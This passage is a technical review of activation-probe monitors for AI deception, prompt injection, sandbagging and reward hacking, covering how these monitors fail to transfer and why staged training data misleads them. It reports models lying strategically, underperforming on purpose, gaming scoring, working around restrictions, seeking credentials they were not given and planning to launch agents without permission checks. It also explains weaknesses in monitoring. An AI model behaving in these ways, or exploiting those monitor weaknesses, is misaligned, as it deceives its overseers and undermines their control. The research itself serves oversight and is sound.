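The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and tokens. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC was associated with each choice, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What varied | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
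| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Collecting facts from more subjects would therefore barely improve these probes, while changing the instructions can greatly change their performance. But the percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. On Gemma they tried only three layers, and every set of facts consisted of factual statements, whereas the instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forgery.

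The paper argues that the pairs matter so much because they capture the intent to deceive, while the facts supply only content. Wording may also matter. The researchers wrote some pairs for particular kinds of deception and others to rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and the 70.6% covers both sources of variation. Noël's probes for evaluation awareness changed direction when only the wording of the prompt changed. A probe could also detect that the model has received an instruction to deceive, whether or not the model forms anything like an intention.

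### The case for specialised probes

To test whether different kinds of deception need different probes, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write instruction pairs for 16 kinds, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies. Several of the datasets came from MASK, a benchmark that gives a model an incentive to lie and separately checks what it believes.

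| Test dataset | Default pair | Best pair for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe for general use had an average AUROC of 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the default. Choosing the best pair for each dataset produced a gain of 0.108. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* therefore recommends that operators decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each, instead of looking for a universal detector.

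The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset. The best of several probes will score well partly by luck. The set of known facts has about 200 replies, so if 16 independent probes all performed at chance, the best would have an AUROC of roughly 0.57. Luck alone can't explain 0.697, but an operator without labelled examples from the new setting would not know which probe to choose. Selection also contributed partly to the gain of 0.032, since the researchers chose the general-purpose probe using held-out examples from three of the ten test datasets.

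Most of the improvement on known facts comes from correcting a reversed ranking. Reversing the original scores would raise the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626, which is more than three quarters of the rise to 0.697. The ranking may have been reversed because, in some cases, the model plays a spokesperson whose job seems to call for a lie. The default probe flagged a truthful reply in one such case as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role.

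The paper also reports tests on synthetic data in which the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance. Matched probes often beat the default on this data, which supports the recommendation for operators who can describe the threat precisely. The recommendation helps less against kinds of deception that nobody has anticipated.

The paper suggests combining specialised probes, but if many ran side by side, their false alarms would add up. If ten probes each flag 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, together they flag about 9.6%. Keeping the total at 1% would require a much stricter threshold for each probe, so each would catch fewer lies.

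Probes trained on examples from the test datasets did far better than any of these, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contained enough information to separate deceptive replies from honest ones in those nine. Some of that information may be specific to each dataset, so a better instruction pair might not recover all of it.

### High-stakes conversations

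Some monitors have transferred well without training on examples from the target domain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes that detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes were trained only on artificial data and tested mostly on data that came from people.

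When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the examples relied too much on particular words. They therefore had it invent a range of situations first, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a classifier based on word counts could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The six test datasets included medical records, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model monitor caught 55%. The researchers therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter.

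We can't credit this transfer to diverse training data alone, because the study doesn't compare these probes with ones trained on a narrow dataset. The labels also helped. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded cases it marked as ambiguous. "High-stakes" therefore meant the same thing in every dataset, and many of the hardest cases were missing from the tests.

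The filtering did not remove every cue either. The probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The phrase "minor wound" could lower its score even when the situation was serious.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the target domain made the probe noticeably better still, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. The artificial data remained useful even when the researchers had 256 real examples to add. For an operator who can label a few dozen conversations, this may be more reliable than counting on the original training data to be diverse enough.

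### Attacks hidden in what an agent reads

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool output an agent had received contained such an attack. Each probe reads one activation just before the agent starts to respond.

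Dong and colleagues built 92 settings by combining four environments, such as banking and travel, with four sets of instructions for the agent and six ways of phrasing the attack. They trained the probes on eight settings. In the hardest test, the environment, instructions and attack were all new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer for each model.

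Some of the test attacks also resembled one of the training attacks. One of the two training attacks is a message that claims to come from the user, with a few extra lines in front. Two of the four test attacks reuse that message, one without the extra lines and one with a list of tool calls added. But the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks. It reached 0.999 on attacks that another language model had rewritten until they fooled the agent, although the rewriting did not aim to fool the probe.

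More training data narrowed the gap between probes' performance on the training data and in new settings. On the hardest test, the Qwen3-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.909 when trained on 256 examples and 0.976 when trained on the full set. Dong and colleagues suggest that a probe can succeed on a small dataset by using shortcuts that fail on a larger one. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that ten examples per dataset were enough. The findings may differ because agents' transcripts vary a great deal even within one setting, so extra examples add new material.

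Training on more settings made little difference for GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.944 after training on one setting and 0.949 after training on eight. Broader training usually helped the other models, but this result shows that a monitor can transfer well without diverse training data. Ordinary training will find the feature a monitor needs if that feature is the strongest one in the source domain.

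The probes also transferred between languages. Dong and colleagues made a Chinese version of the benchmark with the same structure and trained probes for Qwen3-8B on each version.

| Training language | AUROC in English | AUROC in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Joint training removed almost all of the loss, but the training data included the target language, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work in a third language.

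### Do these targets transfer because they are visible in the text?

A careful reader could identify a high-stakes conversation or an injected instruction from the text alone, which may explain why probes for both transfer so well. Before the probes had any examples from the target datasets, language models that read only the text detected high-stakes conversations better than the probes did. When Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read transcripts from other agents, a probe on Qwen3-8B detected the attacks about as well as each agent's own probe. The signal therefore doesn't depend on information found only in the attacked agent's activations.

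Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B probes with three labels. Two record what is in the text, and the third records the outcome of the attack.

| What the label records | AUROC across four kinds of new data |
|---|---|
| The latest tool result contains an attack | 0.959–0.976 |
| An attack appears anywhere in the conversation so far | 0.874–0.932 |
| The attack eventually succeeds | 0.825–0.891 |

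Predicting whether an attack will succeed is hardest, which fits the explanation, because success depends on what the agent does afterwards. But the probe was also worse at detecting attacks from earlier in the conversation than attacks in the latest tool result, even though both are equally visible. The evidence's position relative to the token the probe reads seems to matter too.

Visibility doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned the right thing. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an injection probe for agents that operate a computer. The probe separated injected steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but it did no better than chance at telling real injections from a scrambled control (AUROC 0.489). The scrambled injections had a slightly higher average score (0.997) than the real ones (0.966). The probe may have detected the form of the inserted material rather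 than its meaning. The main test had only 20 injected steps, but the same control would be a useful check on Dong and colleagues' probes.

Harmful requests are also visible in the text, but Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of them in new collections. Those probes were trained on prompts whose phrasing largely revealed the label, whereas the high-stakes probes were trained on deliberately varied and filtered data.

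Visibility in the text may therefore matter mainly because it makes varied training data easy to produce. One language model can write thousands of high-stakes messages in different styles, and another can read and label them. Lies are harder to label this way because the text alone may not reveal them. Instruction pairs avoid this problem by taking the label from the instruction, but they can only produce deception that someone has asked for.

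## Deception monitors tested on other kinds of deception

Operators worry most about deception that nobody asked for, and instruction pairs can't supply examples of it. To find out whether a probe can detect it anyway, researchers train the probe on one kind of deception and test it on others. Ying and colleagues' probes for factual truth failed when tested on sycophantic lies. Many other tests reuse three datasets that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, collected for its own probes.

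### Role-play, insider trading and sandbagging

The role-play set has 371 short scenarios. Each one casts the model as a character with a reason to lie, and a user asks a question that the character could answer with a lie. Bajwa and Poesio use a version that has both an honest and a deceptive answer to each question.

The insider-trading set builds on an earlier experiment that *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes. GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated company, received an insider tip, traded on it and then reported the trade to a fictional manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie. The set now has two parts. In the first, the model reports on its trade and can disclose or hide the tip. In the second, it has already hidden the tip and has to confirm that it used no inside information.

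In the sandbagging set, the prompt tells the model to do badly on some multiple-choice questions and answer the rest normally. A deliberately wrong answer therefore follows the instructions, whereas the model hides an insider tip without being told to.

These labels are open to dispute. Smith and colleagues point out that the insider-trading prompt has the model play a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona. The model may treat the scene as fiction in which it misleads no real person. If so, there is no reason to expect a probe for strategic deception to react.

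In the sandbagging set, the source of a question also strongly predicts whether the response is deceptive. The questions come from MMLU and from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Among the 912 responses in the forum experiment on pooling described earlier, only 21 deceptive ones answered MMLU questions and only 29 honest ones answered WMDP questions. Classifying responses by question source alone gives an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe can do very well within this set by recognising dangerous topics.

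### A replication on five smaller models

That pooling experiment followed up a broader set of transfer tests, which the same researcher published in August 2026. Apollo Research had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for its probes on Llama-3.3-70B, and the researcher reproduced those figures exactly from the released scores. The new tests used five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained one probe on each of the three datasets and tested it on the other two, for a total of 30 tests. The probes used activations from 27.5% of the way up the model, averaged over the whole response.

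On new examples from the training dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 transfer tests, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging did worst, and every one of them ranked the responses backwards:

| Model | Role-play to sandbagging | With the scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
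| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

These five results don't account for the low overall average. Without them, the mean of the other 25 tests is still only 0.52.

Apollo Research used a much larger model and trained its probes on instruction pairs, so the replication doesn't refute its results. But probes trained on instruction pairs also do worse on smaller models. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained on the default pair in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* was barely better than chance at detecting sandbagging. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on instruction pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, and their best one reached 0.706 on role-play, compared with the 0.964 Apollo Research had reported. They suggest that model size explains the difference, but they did not test a larger model.

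Another of their results suggests that how a dataset is built also matters. On a small set called AI Liar, four of their five probes had AUROCs above 0.95. In that set, as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and differ only in the system prompt, whereas in the role-play set the answers themselves differ.

### Why reversing the scores is no remedy

Multiplying every score by −1 would turn the five reversed rankings into fairly good ones, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. However, an operator would first have to know that the ranking is reversed, and they can't learn this from unlabelled responses. A dozen labelled responses would probably be enough, but they would have to be examples of sandbagging, which an operator who has never caught a model sandbagging doesn't have.

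Reversing the probe's scores in every new domain would also lower more AUROCs than it raised, since only 11 of the 30 transfer AUROCs were below 0.5. Real traffic may mix several kinds of deception, and if role-play lies score high while sandbagged answers score low, the probe will miss one kind whether or not its scores are reversed.

### Possible causes of the reversal

The difference in format between the two datasets is one possible cause of the poor transfer, since *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* showed that changes of style alone can make deception probes fail. But the markup tags in the sandbagging responses are probably not the main cause, because removing them hardly improved transfer in exploratory tests on two of the models.

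The topic of the questions is another possible explanation. If a role-play probe scored answers about weapons lower than answers about school subjects, for a reason unrelated to deception, most deceptive responses would score below most honest ones. Ranking responses only by question source, in that direction, would give an AUROC of 0.054, so even a partial dependence on topic could produce the values in the table. Measuring AUROC separately for MMLU and WMDP would test this, although the 21 and 29 exceptions would make the estimates rough.

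The small models also read responses written by Llama-3.3-70B instead of writing their own, and a 1-billion-parameter model may not register that a larger model's answer is a lie. Smith and colleagues warn that a deception test designed for one model may not suit another.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether training on a model's own lies solves the problem. They got open models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These detectors were fine-tuned models, so the comparison with probes is indirect, but the result suggests that training on text the model didn't write is not the only obstacle. Broader training data may help more, since Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, trained on 28 varied families of falsehoods, transferred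 well.

### Searching for components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe trained on role-play data would work better if it used only part of each activation. They used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged activations over the response. An ordinary role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.874 when the model had to confirm that it used no inside information, 0.706 on the model's trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

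Their method starts by putting every coordinate of the activation on the same scale:

$$z_j=\frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ in the role-play data. Yoo and Skapars then apply principal component analysis, which does not use the labels. It finds the direction $u_1$ along which the role-play activations vary most, then the direction $u_2$ perpendicular to $u_1$ along which they vary most, and so on. Each activation becomes 100 numbers, $c_i=u_i^\top z$, one for each of the first 100 components.

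These 100 numbers contain enough information to detect deception in all three targets. Probes trained on labelled target data but limited to the role-play components had AUROCs of 0.936 on trading reports, 0.950 on confirmations and 0.869 on sandbagging.

Next comes a greedy search for the components that transfer:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn. For each one, train a probe on the role-play data with only the selected components, and measure its AUROC on labelled target data.
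3. Keep the component that gives the highest AUROC.
4. Repeat until no addition raises AUROC by more than 0.001.

The probe's weights always come from role-play, and the target labels only determine which components it may use. Yoo and Skapars ran the search on four fifths of the target data and tested the result on the remaining fifth. On average, the search selected 15 components for trading reports, 8 for confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The probes scored 0.929 on trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the targets.

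### What the greedy result shows

Yoo and Skapars treat the greedy result as an upper bound on what role-play training can achieve, because target labels guide every choice. It isn't a strict maximum, since a greedy search tries only a tiny share of the possible subsets. Selecting 14 components involves training and comparing nearly 1,400 probes. Testing on held-out examples keeps the search from fitting the quirks of individual responses, but it can still fit the target's format, topics and surface cues, which those examples share. An operator who had the labels could train a probe on the target directly and do slightly better.

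This kind of search can also make two unrelated domains look related. Suppose that each of the 100 components separates honest from deceptive responses equally well in both domains, but the direction of the difference agrees for 50 components and disagrees for the other 50, as it might by chance. A probe trained on the source and using all 100 has an AUROC of 0.5 on the target. If we discard the 50 that disagree, every remaining component helps. When the best possible target probe has an AUROC of 0.869, as for sandbagging, the formula from the geometry section gives

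$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{50}{100}}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.869)\right)\approx 0.79$$

So the score of 0.832 is weaker evidence of a shared representation of deception than it first appears.

In searches that used all the labels, only five components were selected for more than one target, while random selections of the same sizes would share about four. We would expect more overlap if a few components carried a deception signal common to all three targets.

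Simpler selection rules did not work as well. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as well as using the full activation. Choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data worked well for trading reports, but ranked sandbagging answers worse than chance. The components that best separate sandbagged from honest answers therefore tend to do so in the opposite direction from role-play.

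### Letting a language model choose

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without any target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for surface cues. It described component 62 as a contrast between denying or deflecting and giving details, and rated it 6. It rated component 9 a 3 because that component seemed to separate talk of medical leave from talk of projects.

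No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs, then trained a new role-play probe on only those.

| Probe | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, greedy search with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

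Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Two controls suggest that the choice of components mattered. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both targets, as did the 81 components that the language model had not chosen.

The kind of deception may explain the uneven gain. A contrast between denial and disclosure applies directly to a trader who hides a tip, but a model can sandbag on a multiple-choice test without denying anything. Judging components by their descriptions can therefore filter out obvious surface cues, but it also favours ideas of deception already in the role-play examples. The language model also underrated component 9 by the greedy search's standard, giving it a 3 although the search selected it for both trading reports and sandbagging.

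### Two results for the same transfer

Both studies trained probes on role-play, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested on sandbagging. The forum replication found an AUROC of 0.157, and Yoo and Skapars found 0.606. The forum researcher estimated standard errors of 0.012 to 0.016, so the choice of test examples can't explain the difference. The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Forum replication | Yoo and Skapars |
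|---|---|---|
| Layer, out of 32 | About 9 | 15 |
| Scaling | Each activation to length 1 | Each coordinate to variance 1 |
| Role-play labels (honest, deceptive) | 84, 203 | 59, 172 |
| Sandbagging labels (honest, deceptive) | 512, 420 | 375, 246 |
| AUROC | 0.157 | 0.606 |

The choice of layer is a strong candidate explanation. Yoo and Skapars chose layer 15 because probes had transferred best at that layer in Ying and colleagues' tests. The forum researcher chose layer 9 to match the relative depth Apollo Research had used in the 70B model, but a smaller model may not form the same features at the same relative depth. Layer 9 is also within layers 4 to 10, where Poulis and colleagues' truth probes for the same model reversed on negated statements.

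*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the choice of layer mattered little, but on Gemma 2 9B it compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, none of them early. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* attributes failed transfer in the Gemma 3 models to the geometry of the activations rather than a mismatch of layers, though Llama may differ.

Scaling can change the probe's direction as well. When the penalty on large weights is strong, logistic regression gives each coordinate a weight roughly proportional to its class difference $\delta_j$. If we first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, the weight on the original coordinate becomes proportional to $\delta_j/\sigma_j^2$. Take two coordinates with the same class difference, one of which varies ten times less than the other. They get equal weights without this scaling, and with it the steadier coordinate gets 100 times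 the weight of the other. Scaling each whole activation to length 1 has no such effect, because it divides all the coordinates of an activation by the same number. (The forum researcher describes this scaling in the follow-up, which reproduced the original result for Llama-3.2-3B almost exactly, so the first study probably used it too.)

Datasets with the same name can be labelled quite differently. Yoo and Skapars discarded 38% of the role-play responses as ambiguous, while the forum replication discarded 23%. Dropping doubtful test responses isn't enough to explain the gap in AUROC. The forum's 512 honest and 420 deceptive responses form 215,040 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.157 means the probe ranked about 33,800 of them correctly. Yoo and Skapars' smaller set has 92,250 pairs. Even if it included all 33,800 correctly ranked pairs, the AUROC would be only 0.37. The labels could also contribute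 to the gap through training, since a probe fitted to 59 honest examples may point in a different direction from one fitted to 84.

The responses may also differ between the two studies, since Yoo and Skapars don't state which model wrote their responses. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in the forum replication but 0.869 in their study. The lower score may be due to limiting the probe to 100 role-play components, or to different response text.

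The choice of tokens could have a similarly large effect. Both studies averaged scores over the response, but the forum replication included reasoning that Apollo Research had left out. In the follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, reading only the last four tokens raised the AUROC by about 0.36, more than half the size of the gap between the two studies. An error in how the forum code split some role-play responses is a less likely cause of the gap, since correcting it changed the 3B model's score only from 0.221 to 0.218.

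Researchers could settle the question by changing the layer, the scaling and the tokens one at a time on the same responses and labels. Until someone does, a single transfer score measures a whole procedure, and we can't treat it as a property of the model or of deception. High scores in the training domain don't help researchers choose between procedures. Bajwa and Poesio's training data gave AUROCs of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and the forum's probe for the 8B model scored 0.936 on role-play but ranked sandbagging backwards. Reporting the range of results across layers, scalings, token choices and retrained probes gives much better evidence than reporting a single setting.

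One probe has a strong but reversed signal and the other has a weak but correct one, so neither would be useful against sandbagging. If the scores for honest and sandbagged responses follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest responses would catch about 0.1% of sandbagged ones at an AUROC of 0.157 and about 10% at 0.606.

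## Would a monitor for misaligned intent survive deployment?

In the two sandbagging sets just compared, 40% and 45% of the responses were deceptive, and every response had a label. In deployment, deceptive responses are rare and nobody labels them. The model may take hundreds of actions on a single task, and its developer will eventually replace it with a new version. The monitor has also learned from staged examples, in which researchers instructed or trained a model to misbehave, but operators want it to detect a model that misbehaves on its own.

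### Ten deceptive responses in a million

Suppose that 10 of every million responses are deceptive, and that a monitor catches 90% of them while flagging only 1% of honest responses.

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flags | 9 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of responses that are deceptive, $t$ the share of deceptive responses that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of honest ones that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

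$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate $f$ would have to fall to about $\pi t$, or 9 in a million. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of deceptive responses requires an AUROC of 0.995 at a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.99996 at 9 in a million. A test set with a few hundred honest responses is far too small to measure such a low rate.

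The figure of 10 in a million is invented, but real rates may be just as low. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored internally. In fewer than 0.001%, or 10 in a million, it planned to run scripts that would launch other agents without permission checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also puts the rate of attempts to get around restrictions below 0.01%.

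In both cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, and the monitoring found no strategic deception. Strategic deception, the behaviour that worries operators most, may therefore be even rarer. But these figures include only what the monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

### Longer tasks and new versions

False alarms add up over the actions of a long task, as they do over the tokens of a long text. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will flag 39% of harmless tasks that take 500 actions. A long task also gives the monitor more chances to catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly, but a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless.

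Tests before release may also miss failures in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during internal use in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

Updating the model can also make the monitor less reliable. Fine-tuning can make a frozen probe less accurate, post-training can make the model represent one kind of lie differently from others, and a monitor carried over to another model sometimes fails unpredictably. The operator can still reset the threshold using ordinary traffic, since nearly all of it is honest. But to measure how many deceptive responses the monitor catches, the operator needs examples of them, and usually has only staged ones.

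### Three monitors that detected the situation

A monitor would be most useful if it warned of harmful behavior before the model acted. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports tests of three methods that might do this, each on a different model. All three had encouraging results, but a further check undercut them.

| Model | Method | Encouraging result | Check that undercut it |
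|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | A direction that separates a fine-tuned model from its base | AUROC of 1.000 | No flags in 143 contexts before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where it continued unsafe text |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probes on the last token of an unsafe opening | AUROC of 0.801 for later behaviour | No gain in five of six transfers between domains |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Emotion vectors in a blackmail scenario | Scores that matched the emotions' meaning | No difference between paired prompts until their text diverged |

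The Qwen direction separated the two models perfectly, but an operator who knows which model is running still doesn't know what it is about to do. The 342 cases are a more informative test because the model did continue the unsafe text. But the zeros depend on the threshold, and a lower one might have given some warning.

For the Llama probes, the researchers wrote the beginning of an unsafe response and recorded whether the model continued it. The prompt's domain was almost perfectly predictable from the activations, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the model's behaviour was much harder to predict. The best probe was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

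A probe can score fairly well at predicting behaviour by detecting only the domain. If the model continues the unsafe text in 80% of cases in one domain and 20% in another, with equal numbers of prompts from each, a probe that detects only the domain has an AUROC of 0.80. But it can't predict behaviour within either domain or in a third one. The failed transfers fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

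The Gemma result was predictable, because activations depend only on the text so far. Two prompts with the same beginning have the same activations until they diverge, even if only one ends in blackmail. Models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful action on one run and a harmless one on the next. Activations from before the response starts are identical on both runs, so a monitor that reads them can estimate the risk but can't predict which run will be harmful.

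Fomin and colleagues also steered Gemma with the emotion vectors. The effect looked less specific to emotion once they compared it with steering along directions for unrelated topics, such as cats, weather and sports. If steering along a direction changes a model's behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that the direction represents the model's intent.

Anthropic reported a similar ambiguity in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for credentials it had not been given. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model searched less and refused more often. The feature seems to represent how risky an action is, and it may be active whether the model then goes ahead or refuses.

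The same investigation found that, in otherwise similar transcripts, vectors for positive emotions were on average more active before destructive actions than before harmless continuations, while vectors for careful and analytical personalities were less active. This gives some reason for hope, because it shows that activations can carry some information about an action before it happens. But these are differences in averages, and the two groups may still overlap too much for a monitor to tell individual cases apart.

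### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Real examples of misaligned behaviour are scarce, so researchers often fine-tune a model to misbehave in a known way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models from earlier experiments, each with 1 to 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. For example, some gave risky financial advice and others had learned false facts about baking.

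They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}-h^{\text{original}}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $i$ numbers the texts and $j$ the token positions. When Minder and colleagues added these averages to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. The averages would have revealed little if fine-tuning had affected the models only on relevant topics. An AI agent that could see the results of this analysis identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 exchanges.

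These traces can mislead anyone who trains a monitor on such models. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector $\delta$ to every activation and a weaker signal $m$ only when the model misbehaves. A probe trained to separate the fine-tuned model from its original will rely mostly on $\delta$, because $\delta$ is always present. It can reach an AUROC of 1.000 and still give nearly the same score to the model's harmful and harmless responses. A model that became misaligned through ordinary training might have $m$ without $\delta$, and the probe would miss it.

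The Qwen monitor above has the same design, so a trace of this kind may explain why it never flagged anything. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, which suggests that a monitor relying on traces would have little to detect in an ordinary chat model.

Researchers can make staged models more realistic by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 for identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning. Some models then learned the intended behaviour less well, and Minder and colleagues caution that other artefacts may remain. Researchers can also train the probe on harmful and harmless responses from the same fine-tuned model, so that $\delta$ is no longer a useful cue.

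Staged situations can introduce their own cues even when nobody has fine-tuned the model. After an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulation of the same scenario. The models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A monitor trained on these examples might learn to detect the model's belief that it is in a simulation, as Devbunova's probes learned to detect a test's format. It would then miss a model that causes harm while treating its situation as real.

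### A reward-hacking monitor that worked on new mixtures

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, got better results by monitoring the response itself. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of examples that exploit weaknesses in how a task is scored.

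The monitor learned only from the two extremes, a version trained entirely on Alpaca and one trained entirely on reward hacking. It converted activations from the last four layers into sparse autoencoder features, reduced their dimensionality, and used logistic regression to estimate the probability that each token came from the hacking version. It flagged a response if the average estimate across tokens and layers was at least 0.5.

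Wilhelm and colleagues compared the flags with GPT-4o's judgement of whether each answer was a reward hack. They report F1 scores, calculated as $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flags that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (in monitor's training data) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
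| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (in monitor's training data) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor worked about as well on the new mixtures as on the hacking versions it was trained on, and for Qwen it worked better. Its average score also tended to rise with the share of hacking data. A monitor trained on two versions of a base model may therefore still work on others, which would help operators who fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

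However, F1 scores can be misleadingly high when most answers are hacks. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.89 if 80% of a model's answers are hacks, and 0.95 if 90% are. The good scores in the bottom rows could therefore come from a monitor that detects whether a model hacks but can't separate its hacked answers from its honest ones. A high AUROC within a single mixture would rule this out.

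The monitor may also have learned to detect a trace of narrow fine-tuning, since the hacking data are much narrower than Alpaca. The results for the 5% mixtures are some evidence against this, because the monitor still agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, even though Minder and colleagues found that far less dilution made such traces much weaker. But they measured the traces on unrelated text, and traces might survive more dilution on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

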